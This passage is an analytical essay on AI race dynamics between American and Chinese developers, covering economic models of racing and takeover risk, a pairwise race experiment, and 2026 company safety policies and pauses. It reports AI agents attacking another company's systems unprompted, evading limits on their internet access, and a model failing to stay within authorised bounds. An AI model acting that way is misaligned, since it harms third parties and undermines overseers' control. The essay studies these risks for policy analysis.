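A leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners, while one that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities can only prepare for an average race. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

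The number of teams has a larger effect in this example. Part of this effect comes from narrowing the lead, because with more teams the second-best is usually closer to the best. The average gap between them is two thirds with two teams and one third with five.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy: restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. In their model, two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm goes beyond what is safe, both face a risk of disaster, which grows with the excess.

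The two results differ mainly because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other later, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can each hold back for as long as the other does. Holding back works only if each firm soon finds out when the other has stopped. China and the United States are closer to the second case, since each can react to what the other does. But models that companies use internally for months are the obvious place to hide an advance, and China's approval rules exempt them.

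Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and restraint is the only one when the risk is high enough. At risk levels in between, either is possible. Governments act on the risk they perceive, so the Chinese state-affiliated think tank that ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority would expect a race, as would an American official who thought the danger was science fiction. The developer effect could enter a race model through such beliefs.

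### Li Gan's model of three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. His model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He defines catastrophe as a disastrous failure or a loss of control and interprets the danger as misalignment, so the model is directly about AI takeover.

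Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that spends a smaller share advances more slowly but learns more about safety along the way. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slowing down also keeps dangerous systems in use for more months, so it helps only if the lab learns fast enough.

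The labs hurry because arriving early helps them win customers. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize by 2.5 against each rival. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's value, but each lab counts only its own share of that loss.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Under a common rule that binds every lab, the delay must lower H by at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers H by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, κ is how much a month's head start matters in the contest, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required reduction is 0.0025 under the common rule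 and about 0.083 for a racing lab, 33 times as much. The contest term, κ(N − 1)π, accounts for nearly all of the difference.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
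| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The model's own results are the effects of changing the rules or the number of labs, and they depend heavily on the starting point. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a cut of 21 points rather than 69.

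The model also varies only speed. Every lab spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety research whatever it does about capability, so of the things that make up safety effort, only delay can change. Gan separately tries making all labs spend 25 per cent on safety. The racing labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety spending under a common rule, it is 4.1 per cent. Racing can therefore cancel part of the benefit of extra safety research. (The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.)

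If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the risk is still 57 per cent. This is the most discouraging result for a leader thinking of pausing alone. In *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careful winner is enough. But in Gan's model any lab's AI can cause one, so a leader's effort to prevent takeover protects the world only partly unless it also slows the followers, whichever country the leader is from.

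The labs in Gan's model are identical and can't observe who is ahead, so the model has no gap effect or developer effect. It provides evidence about the structure effect.

### Fewer competitors

If Beijing and Washington each merged their developers, two competitors would remain, and the risk in Gan's model would be 53 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for four or five competitors. That would support OscarD's suggestion that centralising AI projects might leave more room for safety, but the analogy is loose because Gan models companies within one country. He also gives each lab its own compute, however many labs there are, whereas a merged national project would pool its members' chips and might go faster.

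If China merged its developers but the United States did not, the benefit could disappear. In the baseline of Gan's model, four labs race as fast as the model allows, so reducing the number from five to four changes nothing. A Chinese state project that still faced four American companies might be under as much pressure as any Chinese company is now.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry with a fixed pool of resources. Dividing the pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, and they find that consolidation can make people better off. Danger rises with the number of competitors in both their model and Gan's, even though the two treat resources differently, so together they support OscarD's argument more firmly than either would alone. Neither model includes the secrecy or the fear of reporting bad news that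 could come with a state project.

The number of competitors may matter less than who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated large populations of developers that copy more successful neighbours. Where everyone had a similar number of rivals, adding a network had almost no effect on how common unsafe development was. Where a few developers had many more connections than the rest, unsafe development became much rarer. A few widely watched companies could therefore set a standard for the others, although a simulation with a hundred or more developers poorly represents a race between two countries.

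### Full openness and partial openness

Gan finds that the labs would also slow down without a rule on speed if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. They would all work from a shared frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would end. Each lab's research would also move every other lab forward and add to a danger they all share. The labs would then weigh the full danger against the value of arriving sooner, and choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

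In *Racing to the Precipice*, perfect sharing seems to have the opposite effect. If all teams have equal capability, the gap is zero, and the formula gives a safety of zero. The results differ because a team in that model can still win by cutting corners after the sharing, since it alone gains the extra speed. In Gan's model, rivals immediately get whatever a lab discovers by going faster.

Gan notes that in practice labs usually publish with a delay and keep some research private, and that their findings also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out. A leader can also learn from others' openness while keeping its own advances private, and openness does not remove the prize for being first.

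Such partial openness could be worse than either extreme because it narrows the lead without removing the reward for getting ahead again. The benefits of full openness would require the Americans to open up too, which neither government has proposed.

### An experiment with pairs of players

Race models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people play such a race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them at random, and told each to act as a company in a technological race.

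In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe advanced a player by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in that round. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

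Only the winner then risked losing everything from the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and this was multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Even with the highest maximum, a player could gain a lot by playing Unsafe once against a careful opponent. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a player who did the same would tie and earn 59 units. A player who made one Unsafe move would win the whole prize, with a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and would earn about 99 units on average, but the opponent could also play Unsafe.

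Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that players' general attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither. In the main analysis, participants played Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Players did respond to a larger difference in risk. A group added later, with a maximum of 10 per cent, played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the others in tests on the wider sample.

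This is some evidence against a simple version of the developer effect, in which developers who are more willing to gamble make the race more dangerous. It is weak evidence, because a choice between small gambles is a poor guide to whether someone would risk an AI takeover. Players also knew the exact size of the risk, whereas a Chinese and an American developer could disagree about whether the danger exists.

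### What being ahead did to the players

The more interesting results come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after their predictions failed. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants from the second round onwards. They relate each choice to both players' previous moves, who was ahead, and factors such as age and sex.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. When a rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. This would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. So one competitor's carelessness may make the other less cautious even if the lead hardly changes.

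The effect of a lead depended on the previous round. Each further step ahead cut the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter after a round in which both players chose Safe, but raised them after the player's own Unsafe move. The next table shows the summed estimates from the full regression for each possible previous round.

| Previous round | Effect of one more step ahead on the odds of playing Unsafe |
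|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | 19% higher |
| Both players chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

A lead made players more cautious only when they had just been cautious. Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, so both players chose Safe in only a minority of rounds. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore too simple. In a regression that averaged over all situations, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though the difference could be due to chance.

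The finding that a lead makes players more cautious is also fragile. Its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and it isn't significant when the regression leaves out a player's first move. In the preregistered regression, it narrowly misses significance, as does the effect of the rival's last move. The rival's last move has a stronger effect in the main regressions, where it is significant in every version that includes it. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that all these patterns are only associations, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

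The researchers also built a model in which players copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk is low, players who always choose Unsafe do best. At 60 per cent, the most successful players open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 per cent they open with Safe and then copy. If two players who copy each other open with the same move, they both repeat it throughout the race. Choosing Safe early in such a race can therefore matter more than choosing it later.

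### How the leader got ahead

The winners had played Unsafe more often than the losers. The rules guarantee this, because both players start level and play the same number of rounds, so a player can get ahead only by making more Unsafe moves. A one-step lead means two more Unsafe moves than the other player. The result therefore follows from the game's rules and is not evidence about how people behave, but it shows a problem with hoping that the leader will use its lead for safety.

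A lead gives its holder room to be careful, as the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* implies, and leading players in the experiment used that room after both sides had played Safe. But the holder may have gained its lead by being careless, and may stay careless. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round had about 24 per cent higher odds of choosing it later, though this estimate is only marginally significant. A project that had overtaken its rivals by skipping tests would also have managers who had succeeded that way and few staff who knew how to do the tests.

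This adds to OscarD's claim. China is behind, so a Chinese project would have to overtake the Americans to lead. If it did so by taking risks they had refused to take, we should expect it to be less cautious than an average Chinese developer. Most Chinese leads would probably be narrow, but whatever the size of its lead, such a project would have a poor record of using time for safety.

But China could also overtake without taking extra risks, such as by getting many more chips or because the Americans paused. Taking the lead because rivals had paused would not show that a project was especially reckless, although continuing while they waited might count against it. The same suspicion applies within the United States, where a company that overtook a more careful American rival by cutting corners would deserve no more trust than a Chinese company that did the same.

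*Racing to the Precipice* takes each team's capability as given, while players in the game can gain a lead only by taking risks. Real leads come from both capability and risk-taking. Extra chips make a developer faster without reducing safety, but a company can also get ahead by releasing a model before it has finished testing.

### From pairs to states

The experiment did not compare Chinese and American players. About 44 per cent of the participants in the main analysis were South African and 11 per cent were Polish, and there was no reliable difference between these groups and the rest. Even a comparison of Chinese and American players would tell us little about how the Politburo or the board of OpenAI would behave, because the participants were anonymous volunteers playing for a few pounds.

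A state also involves many people, so a warning inside its project might never reach the leaders. In the game, the person who saw the risk also made the decision and lost the money. The players also saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas governments have to guess how careful a foreign project is and would often guess wrong about a secret one.

States have means of restraint that the players lacked, such as negotiation, inspections, threats and promises, and they can change their minds over years instead of minutes. Players who could talk to each other before the race might have behaved quite differently, and China and the United States at least have a dialogue. Each country also has more than one company, and a race with several competitors may not resemble a race between two. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies,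 but its players are language models, whose choices it describes as more extreme than those of people.

The most important difference is that an AI takeover would harm the leader, the follower and everyone else, while a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had it. Only the winner could have a setback, so a player who took risks and still lost wasn't penalized for them. Because a takeover would harm both countries, each would have a reason to want the other to be careful, and the leader would have a reason to help a follower with safety. But each country would also bear only part of the harm that its own haste could cause, which is why Gan's labs race. The experiment can't show which of these incentives would matter more to a government, because its players had neither.

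## What American leaders did with their lead in 2026

In 2026, American AI companies had to choose between slowing down and carrying on, the same choice that players in the race experiment made for a few pounds. The companies were perhaps six to eight months ahead of China, and some of their own systems had begun to misbehave. In his argument from racing, OscarD assumes that an American leader might use part of its lead for safety, but he leaves open whether it would. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading companies, made promises about this and then had to act, so their record is the most direct evidence available.

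### Anthropic's promise to use a lead

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy originally included a promise to pause that didn't depend on what anyone else did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI outgrew its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covered both developing and deploying models.

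Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since 24 February, makes the company's commitment to delay depend on its competitors' progress. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment to get that argument, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

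A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI. Anthropic's working test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The policy has no threshold in months for a significant lead, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one.

Another clause covers close competitors that are careful. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. If a competitor only adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

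The policy requires no delay if a competitor is close and careless. Anyone who shares OscarD's view of Chinese developers should expect that situation if China catches up.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

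Gan's model gives this reasoning some support, because one lab's restraint achieves much less in the model than a common rule does. A promise to match careful rivals also resembles the copying strategies that did well in the race experiment. But Anthropic's version requires evidence about every competitor, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, says the blog had described an earlier conditional offer from Anthropic as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The *AI Safety Index* also marked down the leading companies for weakening their promises to pause.

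The new policy is stricter in some other ways. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It has revised the policy several times since, and the contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from July still lists an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

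The clause about leading probably would not have applied in 2026, though one of its conditions may have been close to met. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This resembles the test of two years' progress in one, though METR may have used a different baseline. The other condition looks much harder to meet. Dario Amodei says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so even if China were years behind, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no other American laboratory would soon catch up.

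### What the other companies' rules allow

OpenAI made its precautions depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could loosen its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

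Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer. It says the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework had no explicit clause of this kind, but its definition of danger had a similar effect. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so an ability that other companies' models already provided might not count.

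These three frameworks let a company take fewer precautions if others do, but none commits it to more caution when it is ahead. Anthropic's clause about leading is therefore unusual as well as weak.

OpenAI's 2018 charter was more generous to competitors. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A careful leading Chinese project could in principle qualify, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI or the US government agreeing that it did.

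### The pauses

The companies held back several models and training runs during 2026, for different reasons and for very different lengths of time.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | The model's abilities | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Training aimed at deployment | An incident in July and early results on Astra | Two weeks |
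| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Not stated |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Incidents during evaluations | Several weeks for the environments |
| From late September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents | Unclear |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal tests | Shelved |
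| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks |

The first and least known case is Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. This is the clearest case of an American company knowingly giving up part of its lead, and the decision came before the summer's incidents. But Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because of what people could do with it, and holding back a release doesn't limit internal use.

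OpenAI had its worst incident in July, when a large group of its AI agents, working on a security evaluation, attacked another company's systems without being told to. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of this incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI planned to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing training and moving resources to safety.

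OpenAI's pause in training aimed at deployment lasted two weeks. Its later post *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began to release Astra six days later. Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks that month. Neither delay was long, but OpenAI gave up more, because it stopped some of its training while Z.ai was already selling access to its model.

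Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents during its own evaluations. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The pause is more relevant to takeover because training environments shape how a model behaves, so changing them might prevent misalignment. Suspending an evaluation only removes one occasion for an accident.

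Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Later that month OpenAI paused without them. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) says the company suspended training and evaluation of its most advanced models to work on safety. The pause followed further incidents in which agents had got around limits on their internet access. More than two months later, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

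At the end of September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Of all these decisions, this is the closest to holding back a model because it might be misaligned. It didn't keep OpenAI from the frontier for long, since GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index by November. Unless OpenAI had trained that model before the pause, it had resumed at least some of its work.

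Anthropic's delay in November is the main exception to the pattern of pauses after incidents. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and stopped the general release of new ones.

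Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so there probably was some delay. It also said in the prospectus that it wanted to protect the model's weights from theft. This protection helps a leader keep its lead, so part of the six weeks went into preserving the lead rather than using it up. Better internal security could also help contain a misaligned model.

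### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company presents the pause as an example of having to choose safety without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It hasn't published a figure for how large the disadvantage was. Siddiqui reports that around that time OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position can sell some of the computing power that a training pause frees, so the pause may have hurt OpenAI less than it would have hurt a company with chips to spare.

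Anthropic also kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose when Amodei announced the pretraining delay, but Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

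Google was the most obvious beneficiary. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that it claims the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. But Google might have released them on the same dates if nobody had paused. There is no sign that Chinese developers gained. Estimates from late 2026 still put them about six and a half months behind, but these estimates vary by several months and could easily miss a gain of a few weeks.

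The delay may also reduce capability less than its length suggests. Gan assumes in his model that a company's supply of chips doubles every six months, so a company that starts training six weeks late begins with about 17 per cent more computing power. Halving the share of compute used for capability research, from 50 to 25 per cent, likewise lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. If these figures are roughly right, a leader can be more cautious than the number of weeks lost would suggest. But its rivals' chips also multiply in the meantime, and a follower that keeps training can still reach the next model first.

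### Calls for everyone to slow down

A company that fears losing its lead by pausing alone can ask its rivals to slow down too. Many of its employees might approve. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by people who work at frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an essay published in August, describes the statement as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, which is a weaker demand than a call to start one.

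The statement is some evidence for a developer effect in America's favour. Over a thousand people in the industry supported an idea that could hurt their employers, who need to keep them. Staff at a Chinese company would probably take a greater risk by signing, particularly if the government saw the race as a national priority.

Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The July incident at OpenAI had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could cause catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

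Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that evaluators have not received everything an employee would see, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

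In the essay, Amodei says that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also says coordinated pacing would provide this time without sacrificing the American lead. He would hold China back while American companies slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against distillation, and he insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States.

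OscarD hopes a leader will use up part of its lead on safety, whereas Amodei would like to slow both countries down and keep America's lead. If export controls failed and China kept its pace, the year or two he wants would be longer than America's whole lead, which he thinks is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He would then have to choose between taking that time and keeping the lead. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that Amodei told CBS News this was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

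Critics attacked Amodei from opposite directions. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that a slowdown would help Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. He also asks why we should assume that America would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. This is the problem of takeover, and a wider lead over China helps with it only if the leader uses the extra time to work on prevention.

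*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the leading company. A rule that slowed everyone equally would help preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a reason to be careful about who writes the rule, but a common slowdown would reduce the pressure to race regardless of the author's motives.

The *Global Times* in Beijing dismissed the essay as a Cold War tactic and argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Combining slower American progress with tighter controls on China may make the third step of Amodei's plan harder, because he is asking for China's cooperation while seeking to reduce its access to chips.

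### The White House accord

President Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared. Chen quotes him as saying he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins". His rejection ruled out, at least for now, the government support that Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI. He thinks the audits could reduce risk by getting the companies to put more effort into safety.

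The accord may therefore lead American companies to devote more staff and money to safety, but not to accept more delay. The government could have made it easier for the companies to pause by binding their competitors to the same limits, but it refused, which left each company to decide on its own how much of its lead to risk.

### Speed limits and thresholds

Both leading companies asked for common limits again on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would bar a company, for 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which exempts safety research.

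Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. The 14-day waits Anthropic has adopted would then add 84 days, less than half of a six-month lead over China. The 60-to-90-day waits Amodei wants Congress to impose would add roughly 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait, but the longer waits could still use up the entire American lead.

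Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed Amodei a few hours later with a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew. Companies would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the model. Infobae reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future.

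They offered no way to enforce this. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. Without a shared measure, a company can't be sure that its rivals have stopped at the same threshold, and common restraint is difficult when rivals can hide their progress.

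Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. In the second essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Like the clause on a significant lead, this promise depends on what Anthropic believes, and nobody outside the company can say what evidence would change its mind.

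### How much of the lead did they spend?

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" for a race this close. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead over China and an eighth of a twelve-month one. If Anthropic's nearest American rival was three months behind, the delay used up almost half of its domestic lead. Relative to these leads, the delay is larger than it sounds, though it affected only one stage of work on one model.

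Most of the other decisions look like responses to things going wrong. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed incidents that publicly embarrassed it, and the first lasted only weeks. A company whose agents have attacked someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about takeover. These pauses are good evidence that American leaders will stop under pressure, even during a race, but weaker evidence that they plan to give up some of their lead for safety, because such a plan would have to work before a dangerous model caused an incident.

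Anthropic's decisions about Mythos and its next model partly fit such a plan. Anthropic chose the timing of both and accepted delays that it expected would make it lose ground to competitors. However, the four-month delay was about misuse, and the six-week delay was partly about theft. The best evidence about misalignment is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders know little about how much alignment work OpenAI did before it released the next version.

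An American leader did use some of its time for safety in 2026, as OscarD thought it might, but it used weeks or a few months, and only part of that time went toward preventing takeover. The comparison with China is also uneven, because no Chinese company had a lead to use and none is known to have had an incident as serious as OpenAI's.

### If a Chinese company overtook them

If China led, Anthropic's clause about leading would lapse. Its promise to match careful competitors would still apply, but only if Anthropic had strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk. Neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek has published a safety framework, so Anthropic could not get that evidence from their documents, even if the Chinese leader was careful in private.

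OpenAI could lower its safeguards if the Chinese leader released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI's stayed somewhat stricter than the leader's. Z.ai has already made a similar release by publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Google DeepMind could argue that its protocols depend on what others do. A Chinese lead might therefore reduce safety effort in the United States as well as in China. In Gan's model, a follower's AI can cause a catastrophe just as easily as the leader's.

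The companies might keep pausing after incidents even if they lost the lead, because customers, regulators and courts would still object if an AI system attacked someone. Planned delays would be harder to defend. Amodei judges how long Anthropic can wait partly by the size of the American lead, and he thinks authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first. An American company that believed this and was behind would have a strong reason to hurry. As in *Racing to the Precipice*, that would leave the leading Chinese project less room for caution.

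A Chinese leader could address this by publishing a convincing case that its models were safe and letting outsiders check it. If every other competitor had done the same, Anthropic would have to match those precautions or delay under its own policy. Z.ai has already promised a framework, which would be a first step.
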